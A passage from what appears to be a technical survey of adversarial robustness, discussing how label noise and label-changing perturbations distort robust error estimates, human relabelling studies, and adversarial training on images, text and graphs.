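Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, had already separated mistakes made before an attack from those made under it. They write robust error as the sum of *natural error*, the error on clean inputs, and *boundary error*, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their definition of boundary error does not require the perturbation to leave the true label unchanged. In the plane, boundary error is 0.458, the sum of the consistent boundary error of 0.328 and a remainder of 0.130.

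An example from the same paper shows what can go wrong when the two are combined. The inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the true label alternates between minus and plus on successive stretches of length ε. Every input then lies within ε of a point with the other label. Zhang and colleagues compare the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is always right here, with one that outputs plus everywhere:

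| Measure | Bayes-optimal classifier | Always plus |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |
| Label-preserving robust error | 0 | 1/2 |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from the set-up. The classifier that ignores its input has the lower robust error only because the other classifier correctly changes its output.

Zhang and colleagues use this example to motivate TRADES, a training method that balances natural error against boundary error. Because neither error is practical to minimize directly, TRADES replaces each with a smoother function of the model's score f:

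average of [ φ(f(x)·y) + the largest value of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) over all x′ within ε of x ].

The function φ is large when its argument is negative. The first term penalizes disagreement with the label, and the second penalizes a change in the model's output between x and x′. A small λ puts more weight on the second term. In the example of alternating labels, training tends toward the Bayes-optimal classifier as λ grows and toward the one that always outputs plus as λ shrinks. The method won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions, so the combined boundary error is useful in practice. But the second term doesn't use the true label at x′, so it penalizes a change in output even when the true label also changes.

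*Robust Alignment* (2026) sorts training inputs in a similar way, into misclassified ones, correctly classified ones near the model's decision boundary, and the rest. It defines a separate risk for each group.

*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) uses a similar formula that gives only an upper bound on robust error. It adds the clean error to the model's *susceptibility*, the share of inputs on which some perturbation changes the model's output. Susceptibility includes inputs that the model already got wrong, so the sum counts some inputs twice. For unrestricted ℓ2 attacks in the plane, susceptibility is 0.683 and the sum is 0.933, while the robust error is 0.708. The difference of 0.225 is the share of inputs that are both misclassified and susceptible. Boundary error excludes those inputs, so adding it to clean error gives the robust error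 exactly.

### What label noise does to the numbers

So far every recorded label has been the true one. Suppose instead that someone flips 10% of the test labels at random, independently of the inputs, while the model stays the same. (Noise in the training labels would change the model itself, which is a separate problem.)

When a label flips, M changes sign, since the model is now "right" where it was wrong and "wrong" where it was right. Write F(s) for Φ(s)². The share of inputs that count as errors at threshold s becomes

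0.9·F(s) + 0.1·(1 − F(−s)).

The table shows the results for the model at 45 degrees and for the perfect model.

| Measure | 45° model, clean labels | 45° model, 10% flipped | Perfect model, clean labels | Perfect model, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Consistent boundary error | 0.328 | 0.314 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistent robust error | 0.578 | 0.614 | 0 | 0.100 |
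| Remainder | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.683 | 0.614 |
| Robust error | 0.708 | 0.735 | 0.683 | 0.714 |

Label noise raises the measured clean error because the model is right more often than it is wrong. On 7.5% of inputs, the model gives the true answer but is marked wrong because the label was flipped. On another 2.5%, the model is wrong but its answer matches the flipped label, so the error isn't counted. Measured clean error therefore rises by 5 percentage points.

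Consistent robust error includes clean error, so it also includes this increase. In the table, a perfect model has a consistent robust error of 0.10, although no consistent attack on it exists. An evaluator who saw only that number might conclude that the model needs repair.

Consistent boundary error is less sensitive to label noise, and for the perfect model it stays at zero. But for the 45-degree model, flipped labels hide real damage on 3.3% of inputs. The model looks wrong on these inputs before the attack, so the measure excludes them. On another 1.9%, flipped labels make the measure count damage that didn't occur. At (0.3, −0.5), for example, flipping the label to minus makes the model's wrong output look right. Raising x2 by 0.3 then corrects the output, but consistent boundary error counts the change as harm.

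Requiring the target score to stay fixed can't remove label noise, because it restricts the perturbation and doesn't affect whether the recorded label was right. An evaluator who knows the ground truth can replace y with the true label. Donhauser and colleagues always compare the model with the noiseless truth, even when they add noise to the training data.

If the label flips are random and their rate is known, their effect can be calculated and removed. For clean error, subtracting the flip rate from the measured error and dividing by 1 minus twice the flip rate gives (0.300 − 0.100)/0.8 = 0.250. Correcting consistent boundary error also requires the share of inputs that the model gets wrong according to the noisy labels but whose output a consistent attack can change. Here that share is 0.206, and (0.9 × 0.314 − 0.1 × 0.206)/0.8 recovers 0.328. The correction isn't valid if labeling mistakes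 are more common on some inputs than others, for example if annotators struggle with digits that lie between two classes.

Noise may also leave the choice between models unaffected. Suggala and colleagues prove that, under the margin condition, any classifier that minimizes the objective based on the older definitions is Bayes optimal, even when that objective uses the noisy label y. Their result concerns the best possible classifier, so it doesn't guarantee that noisy scores rank two imperfect models correctly.

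The same figures apply when no label is a mistake but the ground truth is itself random. If it assigns the plus label with probability 0.9 on one side of the axis and 0.1 on the other, its labels have the same distribution as the flipped ones. The formulas of Vilucchio and colleagues for random labels cover this case, and consistent robust error still splits into clean error and boundary error. No classifier can have a clean error below 0.10. Better annotation would lower the error only if the randomness comes from labeling mistakes, and we can't tell from any of the three measures whether it does.

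### Labels wrong before the attack and because of it

With both label noise and label swaps, the evaluator scores the model against a wrong label. In label noise, y is wrong for x, which affects the results even when ε = 0. In a label swap, y is right for x but wrong for x + δ, which can happen only when ε > 0. Relabelling the original test set corrects label noise, but finding label swaps requires someone to label the altered inputs.

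A wrong recorded label and a perturbation that changes the true label can affect the same input. Suppose an annotator has recorded the point (0.2, 0.5) as minus, although its true label is plus. The perturbation (−0.5, −0.3) moves it to (−0.3, 0.2), where the true label is minus and the model outputs minus. After the attack, the model's output, the true label and the recorded label all match. Robust error still counts the input as a failure, because the model's output differed from the recorded label before the perturbation, at δ = 0.

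Suppose an input x has the wrong recorded label, and the model predicts the true class for both x and its perturbed version x + δ. An evaluation that separates clean error from errors caused by the attack counts this input as clean error, so it doesn't inflate the estimate of attack damage. But the evaluator would need to look at both x and x + δ to see that the model was right each time.

### A bound on harm from shifted data

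Consistent robust error is also useful when nobody is attacking the model, because data often changes between training and use. For example, a new scanner might slightly darken the background of every page without changing the digits. Donhauser and colleagues show that consistent robust risk, their general term for the average loss under the worst consistent perturbation, limits the harm from certain changes of this kind.

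The result covers shifts in the mean of the inputs, where the whole distribution moves by one vector δ and keeps its shape, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and δ orthogonal to the ground truth's weights. A shift applies the same δ to every input, whereas an attacker can choose the worst δ for each one, so the error after the shift can't exceed the consistent robust error at the same ε.

In the plane, the worst shift of length 1 that leaves x1 unchanged moves every x2 up by 1, or every x2 down by 1. Moving them up makes errors less likely on inputs whose true label is plus and more likely on those whose true label is minus. The error is 0.057 on the plus inputs and 0.578 on the minus inputs, so the overall error is 0.318. That is slightly above the clean error of 0.250 and far below the bound of 0.578.

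A low consistent robust error thus guarantees a low error under these shifts, but a high one doesn't mean that they would raise the error much. The guarantee doesn't cover shifts along the ground truth's weights, which can move inputs across the true boundary, or changes in the shape of the distribution. For instance, if the new data contained many more points between the two boundaries, the error could rise above the bound even if the mean stayed the same.

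## Checking labels on real data

Evaluators have to estimate the true label of an altered photograph or film review, whereas they can compute it for an altered point in the plane.

The easiest way to check a perturbed image's true label is to infer it from how the attack works. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) did this in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. They call an altered image *oracle-invariant* if a person would still give it the original label and *oracle-sensitive* if a person would give it a different one. These definitions depend only on the image and the budget, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' definitions of sensitivity-based and invariance-based examples also depend on the model's output.

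Addepalli and colleagues considered it too expensive to have people label attacked images, so they sorted attacks by method. They treated attacks that follow the gradients of an adversarially trained network as oracle-sensitive, because these tend to add features of another class. For example, an image of a frog attacked this way at 16/255 partly looks like a deer. Square and RayS, which use the model's outputs but not its gradients, produce images that still look like the original class, so Addepalli and colleagues treated them as oracle-invariant.

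The choice of attack changes the result considerably. At 16/255, a network trained with their defence classified 35.3% of images correctly under Square and RayS but only 26.6% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The gap of about 9 percentage points does not measure the share of label swaps, because Square and RayS may miss label-preserving attacks and some of AutoAttack's successes may leave the true label unchanged.

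A budget that preserves the label of one image can also be too large for another. Addepalli and colleagues inspected examples and observed that low-contrast images lose their class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. They set the limit for imperceptible changes at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, where many images have low contrast. They assumed that no attack within these limits changes the label, but did not test this with a panel of people.

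### Relabelling the altered inputs

A more direct method is to have people label the altered inputs. For CIFAR-10, the evaluator might ask which of the ten classes the image shows, with "can't tell" as an extra option. Without that option, people have to guess when they recognize nothing, and some guesses will match the original label by chance. The evaluator should also decide in advance how many people have to agree before a label counts as changed.

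This question tests whether the most likely label stays the same. The stricter definitions of consistency are harder to check. If an attack lowers the probability of the original label from 0.88 to 0.62, an evaluator would need about 40 raters for each version of a single image to detect the change reliably. Raters can't report the target score, so the evaluator could estimate it only by assuming a link function.

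The next step is to attack the model under test and save the original and altered versions of every input, including those on which the attack failed. Attacks designed for another model are a poor substitute, because perturbations made with adversarially trained networks change what people see much more often than those made with ordinary networks. The failed attacks matter because if the true label changed on one of them, the model should have changed its output but didn't.

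Raters then label a random mix of altered and unaltered inputs, without seeing the original labels or the model's outputs. No rater should see both versions of the same input, because someone who has just seen a clear photograph of a horse is more likely to recognize the horse in the altered version.

People will disagree with some recorded labels even on unaltered inputs, because some labels are wrong and some inputs are hard to read. The evaluator therefore compares the disagreement rate on altered inputs with the rate on unaltered ones, and attributes only the difference to the attack.

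Finally, the evaluator reports the attack's success rate with and without the cases in which the label changed.

### An example with invented counts

In this invented example, a model classifies 940 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack changes its output on 300 of those 940. Five people label each of the 300 altered images, and five others label each original. Each panel accepts the recorded label if at least three of its five members choose it.

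| | Altered version: panel accepts the label | Altered version: panel rejects it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: panel accepts the label | 220 | 65 | 285 |
| Original: panel rejects it | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 225 | 75 | 300 |

The panel rejects the recorded label on 5% of the originals and 25% of the altered images, so the attack raises the rejection rate by 20 percentage points. On 65 images, the panel accepted the label before the attack but not after it. If every success counts, the attack works on 300 of 940 images, or 31.9%. Removing the 65 from the successes lowers the rate to 235 of 940, or 25.0%. Removing them from the total as well gives 235 of 875, or 26.9%.

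The 25.0% rate is a minimum, because a different perturbation might have fooled the model on some of the 65 images without changing their labels. The evaluator can attack these images again with a smaller budget and show the results to new raters. If the new attacks fool the model on 30 of the images without changing their labels, the rate rises to 265 of 940, or 28.2%.

Counting label swaps as successes overstates the model's vulnerability, but too strict a filter understates it. Suppose the evaluator keeps a success only if all five raters choose the recorded label for the altered image. If 150 of the 300 pass, the attack's success rate falls to 16.0%. To check whether the filter is too strict, the evaluator can apply it to the original images. If 90 of those also fail, the filter is mostly removing images that people already disagreed about before the attack.

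The evaluator can also show the panel a sample of the 640 altered images on which the model kept its output. If the panel gives a new label to 8 out of 100, the model is probably wrong on about 50 of the 640, although robust error does not include these mistakes.

### Attacked photographs

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack on their own CIFAR-10 network at the usual budget of 8/255. The network was more robust than any earlier one on this benchmark, and under attack it still classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of the other 2,629 images, and the three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

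An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges chose the recorded label, or if one of the human judges chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer matched their labels, more than a quarter of the network's failures. Excluding them lowers its robust error from 26.3% to 20.5%. This is strong evidence against the assumption that perturbations within 8/255 never change the true label on CIFAR-10.

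On 39% of the 727 images, or about 280, the network and most of the people chose the same class instead of the original one, so the network was arguably right to change its output. The other images no longer showed any clear object, so neither the old label nor the new one was right. It makes sense to leave these unclear images out of the robust error, but they are not evidence that the network responded correctly.

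On average, the three people chose the recorded label for about 64% of the attacked images they were shown. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people's accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly. They attribute the remaining error of about 10% to images that the attack made invalid.

However, people also made mistakes on the unaltered versions of these images. Their accuracy on the attacked versions was 25% lower than on the unaltered ones. They got about 11% of the unaltered images wrong if that means percentage points, or about 15% if it means a proportion. So 3 or 4 of the 10 percentage points would probably remain without any attack. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that the robust accuracy of ever larger networks will level off near 90%, and they point out that this is close to the human figure. This similarity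 is weaker evidence because the human figure includes ordinary mistakes as well as the effects of the attack.

The raters also knew the purpose of the study. They worked on the project, used a form headed "Guess the perturbed image!", and saw both versions of each image. They saw the attacked version first, so the original couldn't influence how they judged it, but the attacked version may have influenced how they labelled the original. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three raters is a small number, and put some of the images online as a quiz so others could add their own judgements.

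The result also shouldn't be applied to other kinds of attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested an attack that puts geometric masks over images from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Six people labelled 25 images at each difficulty level and averaged above 93% accuracy at every level. At least one of the networks tested did much worse at the easy level and every harder one, even with its answers restricted to the same ten classes.

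This suggests that most of the masked images kept their labels, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest rate of label changes. Even if people had read all 25 images at one level correctly, the true rate of label changes could be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level. Larger panels would narrow that range. *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a framework for human evaluation of adversarial examples.

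### Reviews with replaced words

Many attacks on text classifiers replace words with others that are supposed to preserve the meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether these replacements do. They ran nine such attacks on classifiers that label film and service reviews as positive or negative, and kept only the altered texts that fooled the classifier. Each of 378 people then labelled five altered and five original texts, shown one at a time in random order. Nobody saw both versions of the same text during this part of the study.

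Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people chose the recorded label for 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. They therefore report that people would put 28.1% of the altered texts in a different class. But people also disagreed with the recorded label on 11.2% of the originals, so only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement can be due to the attacks.

That difference doesn't directly give the share of reviews whose sentiment changed. Suppose people misread 11.2% of all texts, altered or not, and the attacks fully reversed the sentiment of some reviews. The attacks would then have to reverse about 22% of the reviews to match the results. This share is higher than 17% because people who misread a reversed review choose the old label by accident. Suppose instead that the attacks reversed no reviews but made some so muddled that people had to guess. About 44% of the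 reviews would then have to be muddled, because half of the guesses would match the old label.

The changes may have reversed the sentiment of some reviews and muddled others. People rated the altered texts less clear than the originals, at 2.60 out of 4 on average compared with 3.44. They had to label each review positive or negative, with no "can't tell" option, so their labels alone can't separate reversed reviews from muddled ones.

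The average also hides large differences between the attacks:

| Attack | People chose the recorded label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) | Texts with new grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 29.0% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 16.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 39.1% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 55.4% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 48.0% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 34.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 50.5% |
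| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 43.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 47.0% |

For BAE and CLARE, people matched the recorded label only slightly more often than by guessing. Taking these attacks' success rates at face value would greatly overstate the classifier's vulnerability. For the last four attacks in the table, the difference from the original texts was not statistically significant.

CLARE added the fewest grammar errors but was tied for the worst at preserving labels. One likely reason is that CLARE and BAE choose replacements with a language model that predicts which words fit the surrounding text, and "bad" fits almost any sentence where "good" does. Because a fluent replacement can still change the label, automatic grammar checks can't replace a check of the label.

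Limiting the number of replacements didn't solve the problem either. A single word can decide the sentiment of a short review, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words replaced and how often people chose the recorded label.

These rates apply to the mix of texts in the study, which Dyrmishi and colleagues balanced across attacks and perturbation sizes. In practice, an attack may produce a different mix. The texts were all in English and at most 50 words long.

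### Using another model as the judge

Human panels are slow and expensive, so evaluators may prefer to use a stronger model as a reference. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, GPT-4 chose the recorded label for 44% of the 2,629 attacked images, while the three people averaged 64% on the same images. Relying on GPT-4 alone would have made the network look much more robust, because only 1,160 of its failures would have remained (11.6% of the test set), compared with 1,902 (19.0%) under the rule that combined all four judges.

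Only the people labelled the unaltered versions, so it isn't clear how much of GPT-4's disagreement came from the attack and how much from difficulty with small, blurry images. In a preliminary test, telling GPT-4 in the prompt that the images might have been attacked improved its performance by about 5%, so the wording of the question matters for models too. GPT-4 is now old, so its score is a poor guide to how current models would do. A newer model might judge better, but the evaluator would still have to test it on unaltered inputs and compare its labels with people's on a sample of altered ones.

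A reference model that is accurate on ordinary inputs can still mislabel attacked ones, because it may share the attacked model's faults. In the plane, suppose the attacked model outputs the sign of x1 + x2 and the reference outputs the sign of x1 + 0.5·x2. The reference is more accurate, but it also uses the irrelevant coordinate x2. An attack that moves (0.2, 0.5) to (0.2, −0.5) leaves the true label at plus, but both models change their output to minus. An evaluator who trusted the reference would discard this consistent attack as a label swap and so understate the attacked model's vulnerability.

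A reference can also be too insensitive. If it keeps the old label after the true label has changed, the evaluator will count changes in the true label as model failures and overstate the vulnerability. If the attacked model and the reference both switch to the same new label, the true label may have changed or the two models may share a fault, and only a judge without that fault can tell which.

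Addepalli and colleagues used a different kind of reference, LPIPS, which measures the distance between a neural network's internal representations of two images. A small distance is supposed to mean that the images look alike to people. When they computed LPIPS with AlexNet, an ordinary image classifier, it did not separate the attacks they considered oracle-invariant from the ones they considered oracle-sensitive. It separated them well when they used an adversarially trained network instead.

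However, they had grouped the attacks by the network that produced them, counting attacks on an ordinary network as oracle-invariant and attacks on an adversarially trained one as oracle-sensitive. The test therefore shows that the distance can distinguish which kind of network an attack came from, but not that it matches people's labels. It may not match them, since Reznik and colleagues found that robust classifiers agree with people less often than people agree with one another.

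### Graphs with known labels

Some data are hard for people to label. A graph, for example, consists of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations, and a classifier might predict each paper's topic. An attacker can add or remove edges, but people cannot easily tell by looking at a large graph whether a node still belongs to its original class.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by generating their own graphs. Each node gets one of two classes at random and features that depend on its class. The probability that two nodes are joined is 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't. Because these rules are known, the Bayes-optimal classifier can compute a node's most likely class before and after an attack.

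The two probabilities explain why a few edges can change which class a node most likely belongs to. Each edge to a node of one class multiplies the odds of that class by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, an average node has about three neighbours of its own class and one of the other. Ignoring its features, this lead of two edges makes its own class about 18 times as likely as the other. If an attacker adds two edges to nodes of the other class, the two classes become equally likely, and a third edge makes the other class more likely.

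The features can outweigh the edges if they differ enough between the classes. Gosch and colleagues set this difference with K, the distance between the average features of the two classes, measured in standard deviations. At K = 1, a node's features count for less than one edge on average, but at K = 5 they count for about nine. The table shows the share of nodes whose most likely class changed when the attacker added edges to nodes of the other class. A node's degree is the number of edges it had before the attack.

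| Edges added | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 35.9% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 76.5% | 66.6% | 47.0% | 3.4% |
| Degree + 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 9.1% |

At K = 1, a classifier that kept its output on all of these graphs with three added edges would be wrong on almost half of them. Gosch and colleagues call a classifier *over-robust* at a node if it was right before the attack and keeps its output even though the correct label has changed. An evaluator who relabels only the successful attacks misses these cases.

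They then measured how many edge changes each classifier withstands, and what share of these come after the correct label has changed. For a graph convolutional network, a common type of graph classifier, this share was 30.3% at K = 0.5 under a deliberately weak attack that could change as many edges as the node originally had. Under Nettack, a stronger attack, the share was 11.4%, because a stronger attack more often changes the classifier's output before the correct label changes.

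An evaluator who only wants to compare classifiers may not need to correct for this. Gosch and colleagues found that ranking classifiers by ordinary robustness gave the same order as the label-aware measure when the attack was strong enough, but the rankings could differ considerably when the attack was weak.

A known generator provides correct labels only for the data it generates. Gosch and colleagues matched the expected number of edges per node in their generated graphs to Cora, a real citation dataset, but their graphs have only two classes and much simpler features. They could not compute the correct labels after an attack on the related dataset Cora-ML. On that dataset, a graph convolutional network kept its output through more than ten edge changes for at least half of the nodes with a single edge. They suspect that the most robust predictions in this dataset are over-robust, but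 someone would have to read the papers to check. A paper's text may identify its topic so clearly that ten misleading citations shouldn't change the label, just as strong features outweigh added edges at K = 5.

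## Training when perturbed examples may carry the wrong label

An evaluator can ask people to relabel a few hundred attacked images. Adversarial training produces far more than that, because it attacks the training data afresh at every step, and nobody checks the labels of the results. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the method as

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ the largest value of L(x + δ, y; θ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

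Here θ is the list of the model's weights, and L is the loss, or cost function. The training program first holds the weights fixed and searches for the δ that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at x + δ, and repeats. The program gives x + δ the same label y as x, whether or not that label is still correct.

Training on a copy with the wrong label can move the weights in the wrong direction, as a single step in the plane shows. The true label is again the sign of x1, and the model starts with weights (1, 1). The perturbation (−0.3, −0.3) moves the plus example (0.2, 0.3) to (−0.1, 0), where the true label is minus, but the model is still trained to output plus. With the logistic loss, a common choice, a step on a plus example adds a small multiple of the input to the weights. Adding a multiple of (−0.1, 0) lowers the weight on x1, the only coordinate that matters.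 The consistent perturbation (0, −0.6) moves the same example to (0.2, −0.3), and a step there brings the model closer to the true rule by raising the weight on x1 and lowering the one on x2.

### How many labels go wrong

Donhauser and colleagues study inputs with independent standard normal coordinates, where the true label is the sign of the first coordinate and the attacker may change every coordinate by up to 0.1. After unrestricted perturbations of this size, about 8% of the copied training labels are wrong.

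A short calculation gives the same number. Against a linear model with a positive weight on x1, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation moves every coordinate by the full 0.1, and it moves x1 toward the other class. So x1 changes sign exactly when it starts within 0.1 of zero:

P(|x1| < 0.1) = 2Φ(0.1) − 1 = 0.0797.

The number of other coordinates does not affect the share, which would be 24% at ε = 0.3 and 38% at ε = 0.5. Unlike random labelling mistakes, these errors all lie close to the true boundary, which the model is supposed to locate.

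### Overfitting without any wrong labels

Adversarial training can lead to *robust overfitting*, where further training past a certain point keeps lowering the robust error on the training data but raises it on new inputs. Wrong labels are an obvious possible cause, since a model that fits mislabelled examples exactly also learns their errors.

Donhauser and colleagues tested this suspicion on linear classifiers trained on noiseless data. They used *ridge regularization*, which adds λ times the squared length of the weight vector to the loss, to control how closely a classifier fitted the data. A large λ keeps the weights small, and lowering λ towards zero lets the classifier fit the data more closely. With 1,000 examples, 8,000 coordinates and unrestricted perturbations of 0.1, the classifier reached 100% robust accuracy on the training data while λ was still well above zero. Lowering λ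 further substantially raised both clean and robust error on new inputs. Stopping gradient descent early avoided this increase, much as keeping λ larger did.

They then repeated the training with consistent perturbations, which leave every label correct. The robust errors were close to those from unrestricted training, and the overfitting remained. Robust overfitting can therefore occur without wrong labels.

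The two attacks differ very little here, which may be why the two kinds of training gave such similar results. An unrestricted attack can exploit all 8,000 weights, and a consistent attack can exploit all but the one on x1. Donhauser and colleagues also prove that, as the number of examples and the dimension grow together, both kinds of training have the same limiting errors. But the theorem assumes that ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so the share of wrong labels shrinks to zero. The simulations at a fixed ε are therefore better evidence that having 8% of the labels wrong did little harm.

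An exact fit can hurt even when every label is right, because some examples lie very close to the true boundary. Among 1,000 standard normal values of x1, the one nearest zero is typically about 0.001 away. A classifier that used only x1 would need a weight of about 1,000 to give that example a score of 1. A classifier that also uses accidental patterns in the other 7,999 coordinates can reach the same score with far smaller weights. The exact fit with the smallest weights does this, and an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit all the small irrelevant weights at once. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that regularization helps by concentrating the weight on fewer coordinates. In their simulations, robust error closely followed how widely the weights were spread, but they have not proved the explanation.

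The effect extends beyond linear models. They also trained small neural networks to distinguish 1s from 3s in MNIST, after removing every image that took any of three networks more than 100 passes through the data to fit. Even on these easy images, stopping early gave clearly better robust accuracy than training to the end.

### When wrong labels help

In simulations with 500 coordinates, Donhauser and colleagues found that unrestricted training gave lower robust error than consistent training once ε was large enough. The training loss with 1,000 examples showed that consistent training could still fit all the perturbed examples, while wrong labels prevented unrestricted training from reaching the exact fit that increases robust error.

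Flipping labels on purpose had a similar effect. Donhauser and colleagues used consistent perturbations, flipped a fixed share of the training labels, and left out the ridge penalty. The classifier still fitted all the labels when few were flipped, but once there were too many to fit, its robust error fell. As they point out, this is not a reason to add noise. A classifier with a well-chosen λ did better than the unregularized one at every noise level.

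For regression under an ℓ2 budget, the connection to regularization is visible in the loss itself. The worst unrestricted perturbation turns the squared error into

( |y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖₂ )² = (y − θ·x)² + ε²‖θ‖₂² + 2ε‖θ‖₂·|y − θ·x|.

The middle term is a ridge penalty with λ = ε². Training with a larger budget may therefore reduce robust error simply because it shrinks the weights. A developer should compare the result with ordinary regularization tuned on held-out data before attributing the improvement to the perturbations.

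### Why not train on consistent perturbations only?

Restricting the training attack to consistent perturbations would keep every label correct, but applying the restriction w*·δ = 0 requires the true weights w*, which training is supposed to find. In regression, the restriction can reveal w* from a single example. Suppose the correct answer is x1 and the only training example is (1, 0.5), with answer 1. Consistent perturbations can change only x2, so a model with no error under any of them must also answer 1 at points such as (1, 0) and (1, 2). Its weight on x2 must therefore be zero, and the training example then fixes its weight on x1 at 1. According to Donhauser and colleagues, consistent training in noiseless regression amounts to knowing the direction of w* in advance. In classification it reveals less about w*, as the overfitting in their experiments shows, but it still requires w*.

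With real data, developers have to rely on partial knowledge of the ground truth. They know that a slightly rotated photograph of a frog still shows a frog, so they can use rotations in training without knowing the full rule for recognizing frogs. They have no similar assurance that every perturbation within a norm budget leaves the label unchanged.

### Copied labels in deep networks

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that copied labels also explain robust overfitting in neural networks. By their definition, labels can be noisy even when each one is still the most likely label for its image. Suppose the true probability of the label "frog" is 1 for many similar images, and an attack lowers it to 0.9. "Frog" is still the most likely label for each attacked image, but if people labelled all of them, about 10% of the labels would be something else.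 The training set labels every one "frog", and Dong and colleagues count this mismatch as 10% label noise.

They prove a lower bound on this noise. Leaving out a correction in ε² and a sampling term, the bound is

(ε/2) · (1 − q) · σ/L,

where q is the average probability that the ground truth gives to the recorded labels, L limits how fast those probabilities change, and σ measures how strongly they curve. More noise is guaranteed when the budget is larger or the original images are more ambiguous. If every image is perfectly clear, q is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

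The theorem also assumes that the label probability curves in every direction of the input space. This excludes a ground truth like the one in the plane, which doesn't depend on x2, and so excludes the directions in which consistent attacks move. In its basic form, the theorem also assumes that the attacker follows the gradient of the ground truth. It therefore describes attacks that weaken the evidence for the label, but doesn't show that a given attack on a real network does so.

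Dong and colleagues perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with an adversarially trained network, kept the perturbed images fixed, and trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. At a budget of 16/255, the new network overfitted markedly, but a network trained on the clean images did not. Gaussian noise caused no overfitting even at 80/255, so large changes to the input aren't enough to produce it. This fits the explanation that label noise causes the overfitting, especially since perturbations from adversarially trained networks tend to change what people see. But Gaussian noise also lacks the structure of an attack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

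Dong and colleagues then replaced the copied labels. They trained one network adversarially, then mixed its predicted probabilities with the original labels to make targets for a second network. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, both at the best point in training and at the end.

| Dataset | Copied labels: best | Copied labels: end | Replaced labels: best | Replaced labels: end |
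|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy lost by training too long fell from 5.93 percentage points to 0.25, so the method is useful whatever caused the loss. The result is weaker evidence that wrong labels were the cause, because targets such as "80% frog" also discourage a network from fitting every example exactly, even if the copied labels were right.

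Another test is data quality, where results are mixed. Dong and colleagues found less robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 when the training images showed their classes more clearly. But in the MNIST experiment by Donhauser and colleagues, overfitting persisted on easy images. Both results are possible if wrong or ambiguous labels worsen robust overfitting but are not its only cause.

Later work hasn't settled whether label noise explains robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is mild at a budget of 2/255 and more severe at larger budgets up to 8/255. The label-noise account predicts this, but the paper offers an explanation based on the features that classes share. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several more explanations, including how training proceeds over time.

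*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) challenges the label-noise account more directly. It divides the training images into those a network can learn robustly and those it can't. When the labels of the unlearnable images were randomly shuffled, robust test accuracy over the course of training was indistinguishable from that of ordinary adversarial training. The network memorized these images either way, and correct labels on them did not protect against overfitting. Defenders of the label-noise account could answer that the attack had already made these labels nearly meaningless, and the experiment can't rule that out. But it does suggest that relabelling the original images would not prevent the overfitting.

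*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) also questions the copied label. It argues that training too thoroughly on the examples a model gets wrong makes the model's output change too little under perturbation. It proposes keeping the original labels but adding a loss term that encourages the output to change with the perturbation.

### Correct labels can still raise clean error

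Adversarial training can make a model worse on ordinary inputs even if every added example is correctly labelled. Raghunathan and colleagues show this with a three-dimensional regression problem. Clean error is again the average squared difference from the correct answer.

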